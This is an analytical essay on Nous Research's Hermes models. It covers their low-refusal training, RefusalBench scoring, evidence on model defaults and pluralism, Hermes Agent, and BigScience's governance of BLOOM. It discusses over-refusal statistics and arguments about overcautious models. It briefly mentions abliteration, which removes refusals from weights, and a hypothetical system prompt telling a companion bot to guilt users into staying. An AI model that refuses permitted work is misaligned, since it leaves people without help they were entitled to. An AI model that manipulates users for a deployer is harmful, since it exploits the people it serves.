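Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang trained Hermes 3 to follow its instructions exactly, including the system prompt, a text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) explains this choice by contrasting Hermes 3 with commercial models that may refuse instructions on moral grounds.

Nous Research argues that a language model can do very little in the world by itself. People give it agency when they connect it to other software, so guardrails belong in those larger systems. Nous compares building guardrails into the model itself to a lobotomy, because it could close off some ideas in advance. It concludes that "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", using George Orwell's word for the offence of thinking something forbidden.

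Nous Research called its Hermes 4 models "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned" when it announced them in August 2025. On the download page for Hermes 4.3, it describes that model as "aligned to you" and promises "the full range of human expression". The emphasis had moved from where safeguards belong to whose values the model should follow, and "neutral" fits the later description less well. If a user opposes assisted dying and wants help arguing against it, a model aligned to that user will take a side, so Nous Research is neutral only in that it lets the user choose the side.

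In October 2026, the list of releases on Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page included no newer general-purpose Hermes model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that Nous is also helping to build NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 Super, due in 2027. NVIDIA has many partners on the project and also announced tools at GTC Washington for testing models for harmful behaviour, so Nemotron may well not share Hermes's approach to refusals.

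### Who is responsible for what

Suppose a hospice puts Hermes on its website. Nous Research supplies a model that follows instructions. As the deployer, the hospice writes the system prompt, which might tell the model to present both sides of the assisted-dying debate and refer anyone in distress to a nurse. It can also add a filter that checks answers before visitors see them. Visitors decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. The hospice knows far more about its visitors than Nous Research does, which is a good reason to let the hospice decide how the model should respond to them.

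The arrangement works less well when someone runs Hermes at home, because the deployer and the user are the same person and there are no external guardrails unless that person adds them. Many adults would want that, but a troubled 14-year-old with a gaming GPU can download the same model.

It can also be unclear who "you" is in "aligned to you". A company that sells companion chatbots could write a system prompt telling the model to make users feel guilty when they try to leave. A model that follows system prompts exactly would presumably do so, and would then be aligned to the company rather than the users.

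Deployers can greatly change how often a model refuses by changing its system prompt. SpeechMap, an open project that tests how models respond to requests for contentious speech, found that xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused more than the company's earlier models. xAI then changed the system prompt it adds to the model. SpeechMap retested the model and reported that it refused less, with its score rising from 77.5% to 94.1% when reasoning was on and from 77.9% to 97.9% when it was off. xAI's users got this change whether or not they had asked for it.

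### How Nous Research trains the behaviour

Nous Research makes its Hermes assistants by post-training other companies' models. It built Hermes 3 and the two larger Hermes 4 models on Meta's Llama 3.1, the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Hermes 4.3 on ByteDance's Seed.

For Hermes 3, the team assembled about 390 million tokens of example conversations and deleted the ones in which a model refused. This is a simple way to reduce refusals, because a model trained only on answered requests learns to answer them. General instructions made up 60.6% of the data and role-play 6.1%. "Steering and Alignment" made up only 2.5%, and the Hermes 3 report doesn't describe the contents of that category.

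Nous Research also had to decide how much instruction-following mattered compared with other skills. It saved the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 3 after each of four passes through the data. The fourth version scored 86.6 on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions, and the third scored 81.3. But the third did better on general knowledge and reasoning and had a higher combined score under the team's formula, so Nous Research released that version.

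Hermes 4's training set was much larger and kept a significant part of the Hermes 3 data. It had about 3.5 million examples with step-by-step reasoning and 1.6 million without. The DataForge software made training examples from web pages. For example, it might turn a news article about an assisted-dying bill into a debate transcript, then have a model write a task based on it, such as analysing the best speech. Another model answers, following a system prompt written for that type of task, and the AI judge grades the result.

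The judge usually assessed qualities such as coherence and style, so a well-written analysis could pass even if it treated one side of the debate unfairly. Teknium and colleagues also trained Hermes 4 on the intermediate steps, so it learned to write tasks and to produce and grade answers. Hermes may have learned whatever standards the judging model applied, along with the answers.

For subjects where tasks depend on who is asking, the team used a model to generate fictional users. One wants help with a slow, inaccessible dashboard for tracking disease on poultry farms. This makes the requests more varied, but how the model portrays AI users and what they want still shapes the result.

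### Prompts and role labels

When asked who it was with an empty system prompt, the largest Hermes 3 model replied as if it were confused and couldn't remember anything. Most chatbots would have introduced themselves as an assistant, but this model needed to be given the role of a helpful assistant.

The Hermes 4 team tried two other changes. First, they used a system prompt to tell several models to stop flattering the user. Most became less polite on the surface but reasoned as before, while Hermes 4's written reasoning included an explicit aim to avoid deferring to the user. Second, they replaced the word "assistant", which chat software uses to mark the start of the model's turn, with "me". With a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 then often spoke as a peer in the first person and gave fewer disclaimers about being an AI.

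Teknium and colleagues conclude that Hermes 4 has more "behavioral plasticity" than other large open models. Their evidence is sample conversations, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred, so it suggests a difference but doesn't measure it. If one word in the formatting can change the model's persona, a deployer such as a hospice could set up its software slightly wrong and get behaviour it never tested.

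A small group made these choices. Ryan Teknium, Jeffrey Quesnelle and Chen Guang wrote the Hermes 3 report. All three also wrote the Hermes 4 report, with Roger Jin, Jai Suphavadeeprasit, Dakota Mahan, Joe Li, Shannon Sands and Karan Malhotra. The Hermes 4 team thanks outsiders for computing credits, technical help, test results and a tool-use dataset, but mentions no outside advice on what the model should refuse. Their recipe also carried over to Hermes 4.3.

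### Does Hermes follow instructions well?

A steerable model must be both willing and able to follow instructions. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 with reasoning, while the other large open models in the report scored between 90.0 and 91.6. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 scored 74.8, compared with 91.6 for Alibaba's own Qwen3 assistant of the same size. Hermes 3 had also trailed Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants at all three sizes, with the largest gap at the smallest size, where it scored 62.3 to Llama's 80.2.

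These are Nous Research's own figures, and independent results don't look better. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis also uses a test of precise instruction-following called IFBench. LLMBase's *nous-research Models* lists the company's score for the largest Hermes 4 as 32.7%, and Opper's *Hermes 4* gives 31% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Both tests mostly use constraints that a program can check, such as writing every third word in French. A model can do badly on these and still play a convincing preacher. But someone who wants answers about assisted dying to follow a ten-point policy needs a model that follows every point, and judging by these scores, Hermes would not be the obvious choice.

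### How RefusalBench works

To build RefusalBench, the Hermes 4 team identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts by hand. The team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each answer was a refusal and averaged the results of five runs.

In three of the categories, a model earns credit for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The score is therefore

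score = (ordinary prompts answered + special prompts refused) ÷ 166

The download page for Hermes 4.3 labels this number "% of Questions Answered", which is wrong for those three categories. Suppose that they contain 16 prompts, about three times the average category:

| | Ordinary prompts answered (of 150) | Special prompts refused (of 16) | Score | Questions really answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
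| Model A | 108 | 16 | 74.7% | 65% |
| Model B | 124 | 0 | 74.7% | 84% |

Model A and Model B get the same score, even though Model B answers every request about trafficking and self-harm and Model A answers none. Nous Research has published the models' answers, so anyone could calculate the two parts of the score separately.

In August 2025, the largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1, ahead of Grok 4 at 51.3 and GPT-5 at 11.3. The gap between Hermes and Grok is about ten prompts, so a different choice of prompts might have closed it. GPT-5's score is close to what a model would get by refusing everything, which is 9.6% if the three categories contain 16 prompts. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored only 4.8, so 16 may be too high, or gpt-oss-20b may have lost credit by responding to some prompts about suicide with support instead of a refusal.

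The Hermes models' own scores vary widely:

| Model | Starting model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | Seed-OSS 36B | 72.3 | 74.6 |

Hermes 4.3 scored 74.6, only 0.3 points above the 74.3 that the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 had already scored. Nous Research presents the result as a big improvement on its "previous best" of 59.5, from the 70-billion-parameter model.

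The 14B model has the highest score of the three Hermes 4 models with reasoning on and the lowest with reasoning off. Nous Research trained all three on the same main dataset but gave the 14B model extra training to shorten its reasoning, which complicates the comparison. The starting model may explain part of the difference, since Alibaba's Qwen3 14B assistant also refused much less with reasoning, scoring 42.2 with it and 23.4 without.

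Even models with the best scores can refuse many prompts. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1, which means it lost credit on about 71 prompts. On the assumption above, at most 16 of those were special prompts that it answered, so it must have refused at least 55 of the 150 ordinary ones. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that Hermes 4 would respond to "nearly any request". Nous Research removed refusals from the Hermes 3 training examples, but a model can also learn to refuse from the web text in its pretraining. Some developers go further and edit a model's weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. Nous Research excludes such models when it claims the record for Hermes 4.3.

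### What the score leaves out

Claude Sonnet 4 checked only whether the model had refused, so a confident but useless answer counts as much as a good one, and answering a sensitive but harmless request counts as much as helping someone commit a crime.

In a separate benchmark, also called *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle questions about biological research. They argue that the refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly. On the benchmark's results page, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but of these, Grok 4.20 refuses 3% of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refuses 91%. The researchers subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on prompts a model should refuse. A model that refuses 95% of the dangerous prompts would score 0.92 with Grok's refusal rate on harmless ones and 0.04 with Kimi's. Nous Research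 could publish a similar comparison for Hermes.

Giving credit for refusals can also reward the wrong response. Suppose a man with a terminal illness writes that he wants to die and asks what his options are. A flat refusal may leave him feeling worse than a kind answer that explains palliative care, describes the law where he lives and encourages him to call someone. A judge who looks only for refusals might credit the flat refusal instead.

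RefusalBench also doesn't test whether a model treats opposed viewpoints equally well. A model could write a strong speech for assisted dying and a weak one against it, and both would count as answers. SpeechMap looked for this kind of imbalance and found that models complied with 61% of requests to argue for traditional gender roles but 92.6% when the genders were reversed, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models give competing political views "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". That would be a better test of neutrality than counting refusals, though Anthropic, like Nous Research, was grading its own models.

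A model can score low on RefusalBench and still respond to political prompts. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, gave models more than 500 prompts on sensitive political and social issues, many of them requests to argue from a particular viewpoint. It ranked Grok 4 first for openness and GPT-5 second. GPT-5 had scored only 11.3 on RefusalBench, so it seems to refuse most of the prompts Nous Research collected while still writing arguments for many contested positions.

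The Hermes reports give no comparable figure for the models' political lean. The independent scores that LLMBase lists cover knowledge, maths, code, tool use and instructions, but not politics or safety. Outsiders could use the published weights to test the models' political lean. In the Hermes 4.3 announcement, Nous Research told "@xl8harder", apparently the developer behind SpeechMap, that they were welcome to the centrally trained version.

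### Misuse and user autonomy

Nous Research is concerned that the people who run large AI services influence what users can say with them, and there is recent evidence that they do. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. A dissident who wants to write a pamphlet against such a regime has good reason to want a model that follows her instructions.

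Critics of models that rarely refuse requests worry about fraudsters who want a thousand convincing messages, people who might harm themselves, and users whose delusions a compliant model would play along with. The Hermes 3 argument doesn't deal with these cases well because it treats a model's output as close to thought, dangerous only when software acts on it. But text can do harm without any further software once a person reads it, for example if a model persuades a frightened man that his family wants him dead.

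A determined fraudster can remove refusals from a downloaded copy of an open model, so Nous Research can fairly reply that refusals offer limited protection. But many people never change a model's defaults, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to start by editing its weights, so refusals can still protect these people.

A developer can train a model to argue any side of the assisted-dying debate and still have it refuse to help plan a poisoning, but supporters of Hermes sometimes treat all refusals alike. Tommy Shaughnessy, an investor in Nous Research, complained of disclaimers and excessive caution that are "annoying as hell". VentureBeat attributes his remark to the company in a section heading, and the company itself uses the word "censorship". Nous Research nevertheless accepted the distinction in principle when it gave credit for refusals in three categories. Those exceptions are moral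 judgements, and most people would probably agree with them. The dispute is therefore about which requests belong on the list of exceptions, which so far Nous Research's own staff have drawn up.

### Hosted models and Hermes Agent

Since 2024, Nous Research has built Hermes Agent, the kind of system where it said guardrails belong. The program runs on a user's own computer or server, remembers earlier work and can act through email and chat apps. It can also pass jobs to sub-agents with their own terminals, according to The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform*. The claim that a language model has very little agency applies much less to a model running inside this program.

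The desktop version lets users choose among five places for the agent to run its commands, including Docker, which can isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Isolation may keep a mistaken command from deleting the user's files, but it would not stop the agent from sending a cruel email through an account it has permission to use.

What the agent refuses depends heavily on the model it runs, which need not be Hermes. Nous Research offers more than 300 models through Nous Portal, on free and paid plans. Given the same task in the same agent, one model could refuse and another could complete it. Outside developers can add another layer. Melamorsicata's *Conduit* (2026) describes an iPhone app for Hermes Agent that an independent developer built without the company's support. Nous Research distributes the agent under the MIT licence, so users may alter or remove any safeguard in the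 code.

Nous Research has more control over the models it hosts. When someone uses Hermes through the company's own chat site, Nous Research is both developer and deployer, so by the reasoning in the Hermes 3 report, it is responsible for the guardrails there. Users would need to know those guardrails and the system prompt the company adds to judge how neutral the model's answers can be. In an August 2026 overview, Nous Research links to its development principles and product documentation but lists no usage policy for hosted models or for Hermes Agent, though its website links to general terms.

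## Do models that refuse less bring more plural values, or a different default?

Hermes refuses fewer requests than most models, so its users can get text that other assistants won't write. Value pluralism also requires people to use models that express different reasonable values. A model that never refuses could still give every user the same answer about assisted dying.

### Three kinds of pluralism

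*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully takes on a perspective someone asks for. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

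Suppose that 55% of the people in a country would allow assisted dying for the terminally ill only, 15% would allow it more widely, and 30% would forbid it. A researcher asks three models 100 times each whether it should be legal, then asks each for a speech against it. The results might look like this:

| Model | Presents the range of views | Writes the speech against | Answers out of 100 (terminal illness only / wider / forbid) |
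|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | No | No | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Compliant | No, it gives its usual view | Yes, but adds the case in favour | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| Steerable | Only if asked | Yes | 98 / 2 / 0, unless the prompt names a view |

The compliant model refuses nothing and still fails all three tests. The steerable model writes a faithful speech and can list the reasonable views when asked. It would match the country's opinions only if someone told it which view to give each time.

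Each kind of pluralism also has a drawback. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model presenting every view may give a weak claim too much weight, that a steered model may stereotype the group it is meant to represent, and that a model matching a population will repeat its common prejudices. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of the answer, and that longer answers are harder to read.

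### The argument for refusing less

The case that fewer refusals lead to more plural values rests on three premises:

1. When a model refuses, the developer's values override the user's.
2. Without refusals, users choose which values the model expresses.
3. Users have different values.

If all three hold, models that refuse less should produce texts that express different values.

The best objection to premise 1 is that refusals account for very little of a developer's influence. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 1,000 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They sent the resulting prompts to eight models available in November 2024 and used one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to classify the stance of each response.

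When the wording was neutral, the models almost never refused. One of the eight refused most requests on one issue, and the rest did not do so on any. Yet each model had a usual stance, one it took in at least half its responses, on more than 70% of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was usually balanced on 69 of those and leaned for or against on the other 111.

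Refusals arguably matter more when users ask for a text that takes a particular side. When the researchers asked for positive texts, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused on 24 issues. However, 25 of the issues in the study concerned crime or hateful ideologies, so many of those refusals were probably responses to requests to praise things like domestic violence. Refusing to argue one side of the assisted-dying debate imposes the developer's values, but a developer who removes all such refusals still influences every text the model writes.

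### Compliance is also a default

Suppose Ana asks Hermes for "a short post about assisted dying" and says nothing else. The model has to pick a tone and an opening, perhaps a patient in pain or a disabled woman who fears pressure from her family. It will write either "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide", and it will either reach a conclusion or leave the question open. Ana has chosen none of this, so premise 2 doesn't hold for her post. Even a post that balances both sides reflects a view about how people should discuss the subject.

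The model learned these habits from its training data. Nous Research built much of Hermes 4's data from web pages, preferring recent ones. Teknium and colleagues describe using DeepSeek-R1 to write the reasoning and answers for tasks set by fictional users. DeepSeek's model may therefore have strongly influenced how Hermes responds when it complies with a request.

The three categories in which Nous Research gives models credit for refusing are also defaults. In one of them, suicide and self-harm, most people would probably see a refusal as basic care, but someone who believes that a competent adult has a right to end her life may see it as a moral position.

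Defenders of premise 2 can answer that a default takes nothing away from users who can change it. Ana could ask for a post that opposes assisted dying and get one. The strength of this reply depends on whether models follow such instructions equally well whichever view the user requests.

### Steering works unevenly

In IssueBench, most attempts to steer a model succeeded. When asked, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues and consistently negative ones on 197. For the two least steerable models, about 58% of attempts succeeded.

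However, the models often hedged. When asked for positive texts, GPT-4o-mini usually mentioned the opposing view on 77 of the issues, and when asked for negative texts, it did so on 86. The stronger its usual stance on an issue, the harder it was to steer away from it. The more often it wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it tended to write purely negative ones on request (correlation −0.65). Someone who agrees with the model therefore gets a one-sided text more easily than someone who disagrees.

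*VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a similar pattern for broader values. The researchers prompted models to value or reject something, either slightly or strongly. The models' support for conformity barely changed in either direction. They readily expressed more support for hedonism and most rights but resisted expressing less. Some models were much easier to steer than others, with xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among the easiest.

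A model that seems neutral at first can also be easier to push one way than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which researchers pushed models towards one option in a dilemma and then towards the other. In 44% of the triage cases where a model began with no preference, it moved significantly more easily in one direction.

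People who have a model's weights can try to steer it by adjusting its internal activations directly, without prompts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tests this on two open-weight models. In one of them, 4 of 18 general traits still resisted steering, so access to the weights doesn't make every trait easy to change.

Hermes might do better than these models. Teknium and colleagues found that when a prompt was clearly fictional, Hermes 4 usually treated it as role-play and stayed in character, while most other models still put compliance with their developers' policies first. But they compared sample texts and did not have people who hold a given view judge how faithfully Hermes expressed it. A central point of *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is that steering succeeds only if the output faithfully represents the requested perspective, not merely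 if the prompt changes the output.

### Do users tell the model what they want?

Good evidence supports premise 3. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests, and 25 people choose between the answers in each of 500 pairs. The judges often disagreed about which answer was better.

People with different values can type the same prompt. A hospice nurse and a bishop may both ask for "a short post about assisted dying", and the model then cannot tell them apart. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that users have different values and also state them.

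IssueBench can't show how often users change a model's default. Its requests came from real users, but the annotators removed phrases that favoured one side so that they could control the wording. A company with access to its users' conversations could count how many include a viewpoint, a persona or a custom system prompt. Without such a count, nobody can assume that an option to change the default has much effect on what most people read.

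When a student asks for an essay on a subject she has never considered, the default may be the first argument she reads. A defender could say that people who care about an issue will state their view and the rest are happy with the default. This is plausible for Ana, who has thought a lot about assisted dying, but the student is new to her subject, so it is less plausible for her.

Jiang and colleagues also found that AI judges matched human ratings less closely when people disagreed with one another or rated the answers about equally good. Nous Research used an AI judge to decide which training answers to keep. On a question that divides people, such a judge may consistently favour one kind of answer where a group of readers would be split.

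### Do different models give similar answers?

Even users who never write a detailed prompt could get different values by choosing different models. Jiang and colleagues tested this idea by asking each of 25 leading models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

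When a model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original comparison was too easy. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will score as more similar than unrelated texts even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.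 In the researchers' own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They also found that a different prompt could reliably make answers more varied, which helps people who know to ask for variety.

Neither paper compared the models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does, in several languages:

| Whose answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
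| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Models were more alike than people were, but switching models still added variety. By these figures, it closed about half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. A network that trained more models could therefore add a little variety, even if nobody designed them to differ.

Metaphors about time are weak evidence about values. IssueBench is more relevant, and the models it tested were even more alike. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each pair of models took each stance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The most different pair averaged 0.02.

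The two issues on which the models differed most both concerned Chinese politics. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B often wrote positively about China's political system, while the other models were more negative. So a developer's circumstances can change a model's default stance, at least on some subjects. This matters for decentralized training because INTELLECT-2 and the smallest Hermes 4 both started from Alibaba models and may have inherited some of these stances.

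IssueBench included no Hermes model and no model trained on a decentralized network. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues prompted came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The closest relative of Hermes in IssueBench is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant, because the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 also started from Llama 3.1. Llama's default stances may have survived Nous Research's training or changed a lot. Someone could find out by running the IssueBench requests on Hermes.

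### Post-training and the spread of opinion

A base model imitates many writers who disagree with each other, and post-training teaches it to answer as one assistant. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measured what this does to the spread of its answers. They gave models questions from opinion surveys and other sources and compared the probability of each answer with how often people gave it. These are the differences on a set of global opinion questions, where 0 is a perfect match:

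| Starting model | Base model | Developer's assistant | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The assistants concentrated too much probability on one answer and were worse than the base models at adapting to a person or task from examples. They were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7.

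Qwen3 14B is also the starting point of the smallest Hermes 4 model. The test used Alibaba's assistant rather than Nous Research's, so it doesn't show how Hermes would score. But deleting refusals from the training examples wouldn't obviously prevent this narrowing, since a model can learn to give one confident answer from examples without refusals.

The evidence is mixed. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), post-training moved OLMo 2 closer to human opinion on one survey but further from it on two others. In the Spectrum Tuning tests, base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so a user would often get something that didn't answer the question.

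A model may also have learned more about public opinion than its ordinary answers show. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models gave nearly the same reply each time when asked to answer as individual Americans, but did better when asked directly what percentage of a group would choose each option.

Developers can avoid much of the narrowing by training for variety. Spectrum Tuning, a post-training method, uses examples of many people's differing answers. In 20 of 21 comparisons, the tuned model matched human responses at least as well as the base model did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives in one answer. Both methods make pluralism a training objective, while a run creator who only removes refusals does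 nothing to ensure it.

Networks that publish base models give other developers more options. A developer who wants a wide spread of opinion could start from the base version of Covenant-72B instead of the chat version, though its training text comes mostly from the web and may not represent the public.

### One user and a whole society

Fewer refusals can make one person freer and still make public debate more uniform. Return to the country where 55% of people would allow assisted dying for the terminally ill only, 15% would allow it more widely and 30% would forbid it. A million people ask the steerable model for a post on the subject. One in ten states a view, and the model expresses it faithfully. The others get the default. If both groups hold the same mix of views as the whole country, the result is:

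| View | People who hold it | Posts that express it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for terminal illness only | 55% | 93.7% |
| Allow more widely | 15% | 3.3% |
| Forbid | 30% | 3.0% |

Ana states her view and gets what she asked for, so the model has served her well. But almost a third of the country opposes assisted dying, and only 3% of the posts express that view. A model that refused would have frustrated all one million users, but those who then wrote their own posts would have expressed their own views. In practice, many would have used another model or written nothing, so refusals are a poor way to protect public debate.

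In IssueBench, the models' default positions were more one-sided than the views of the people they might influence. Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. On 17 of them, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On 10, they were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, while the models clearly leaned against it. The voter data came from volunteers on a website, and 20 issues may not represent American politics, so the exact size of the gaps between models and voters is uncertain.

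A shared default is a concern on questions where informed people disagree. But all the models could write negatively about domestic violence without narrowing any reasonable debate.

Assistants with different defaults could also produce a range of values without relying on system prompts. Suppose three popular assistants had different default views on assisted dying, and people mostly chose the one that suited them. The posts would then reflect the country's views fairly well. Decentralized networks could contribute most by training assistants with deliberately different defaults.

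### How to tell pluralism from a new default

Researchers could measure how far the texts that people actually get differ from the views that people hold:

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − hᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of texts that express view i, and hᵢ is the share of people who hold it. D is 43 percentage points if no user in the example states a view, 38.7 if one in ten does, and 21.5 if half do. The formula doesn't include the number of refusals, so a developer could eliminate every refusal without lowering D.

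To apply this to Hermes, researchers would need three kinds of evidence. They could start by sending neutral requests about a few hundred contested issues to Hermes 4.3 and to ByteDance's own assistant, which shares its starting model. If Hermes refused less but took the same stances, Nous Research would have removed some limits and kept the same default. If Hermes took different stances just as consistently, Nous Research would have replaced one default with another.

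Researchers could ask Hermes to argue each side of an issue, then have people who hold each view rate the arguments for their own side without knowing which model wrote them. Equal ratings for the two sides would be much better evidence of steerability than a refusal score.

The last kind of evidence is how people use the models. Researchers would sample real conversations, count how many users state a view, and calculate D for all the texts together, including those from other models. They would also need a group of people to answer the same requests. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) proposes comparing model outputs with individual human responses, which can reveal that a particular view is missing even when the outputs look varied on average.

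A falling D would be a sign of pluralism, whether it fell because users steered one model or because they used models with different defaults. Researchers should calculate it only for reasonable views on contested questions. Otherwise, a model could get a better score for denying the moon landings as often as the public does.

Anyone with enough computing power can run the first two tests on published weights. The conversations are harder to get. Nous Research could sample them from its own chat site with users' permission, but people who run Hermes at home leave no record with the company. They are probably the most likely to write their own system prompts, so sampling only the chat site could make Hermes look less pluralistic than it is.

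## How did BigScience share decisions that compute networks leave to organisers?

BigScience, a research project that ran mostly on volunteers' time in 2021 and 2022, invited people to influence a model's values during its development. Its participants built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, and trained it on one public supercomputer in France. The hardware was more centralized than Psyche's, but hundreds of people worked on the kinds of choices that Nous Research made by itself.

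### One supercomputer and 30 working groups

The project began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are the French public bodies that own and operate Jean Zay, a supercomputer with close to 2,700 GPUs. According to the case study *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three soon decided to train a very large language model, with around 100 billion parameters. Most people who joined later could influence how the model was built, but not the decision to build it.

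GENCI granted the computing time. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report that training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. They formed working groups on subjects such as data, law, evaluation and engineering, and the number of groups grew from 10 to 30 as participants proposed new ones. The groups' chairs held a call every two weeks. Most discussion took place in writing, on Hugging Face's company chat system and in shared documents that anyone could read but only a group's members could edit.

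BigScience made decisions by consensus. Before a group moved ahead, it was supposed to address the concerns of every participant who had relevant expertise or was directly affected by the decision. This gave a good objection more weight than a majority vote would have, but someone still had to judge whether the group had addressed it.

### The charter

Participants wrote an ethical charter to guide later decisions. Its values include openness, reproducibility, responsibility, diversity and inclusivity. The drafters let people rank these values differently without treating any as unimportant.

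Any participant could comment on the charter, but few did until there was a first draft. Akiki and colleagues report that arguments over how to define the values were emotional, so the drafters alternated live meetings with periods of written comments. Participants adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but left less room to discuss individual points.

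Researchers had to commit to the charter before they could download the first release of the training data, and the drafters of BLOOM's licence used it when deciding which uses to forbid. But the charter's values mostly concern how people should do research, so a team could follow all of them and still produce a model that argues for only one side of the assisted-dying debate.

### Languages and data

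BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, it then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three or more participants who were fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select sources and guide the processing. The final list had 46 languages.

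*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how BigScience built its training data, ROOTS. Participants listed 252 sources at hackathons organised with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range. Participants selected the sources of 62% of the text.

The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages. BigScience added it because participants' sources left the project about a third short of the text it needed, and because a model trained without web pages would have been hard to compare with earlier models, which relied heavily on them. Native speakers chose the filter settings for their own languages, including lists of words that indicate pornographic spam. Le Scao and colleagues explain that it matters who writes such lists, because a list meant to block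 pornography in another project also removed text about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages whose speakers had supplied settings. The filters removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones.

A software bug limited the computer code from GitHub to files under GPL licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code. Participants might otherwise have debated which licences to include.

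English makes up 30% of ROOTS, compared with almost three-quarters of the data planned for Consilience. A BLOOM user who asks about assisted dying in Arabic may therefore get an answer that draws more on what Arabic speakers have written. But many of the 46 languages in ROOTS have little text. The 21 Niger-Congo languages together supply less than 0.03% of the data. English has 485 gigabytes, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short book.

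Yoruba speakers had a say in BLOOM's data, but the model could barely translate Yoruba into English. It scored 4.1 in translation tests where higher is better, compared with 37.4 from Swahili to English and 45.6 from French to English.

### The data-governance proposal

One working group designed a permanent organisation to manage language data. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) set out the plan in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*. Suppose a Yoruba radio station wants to share transcripts of its programmes:

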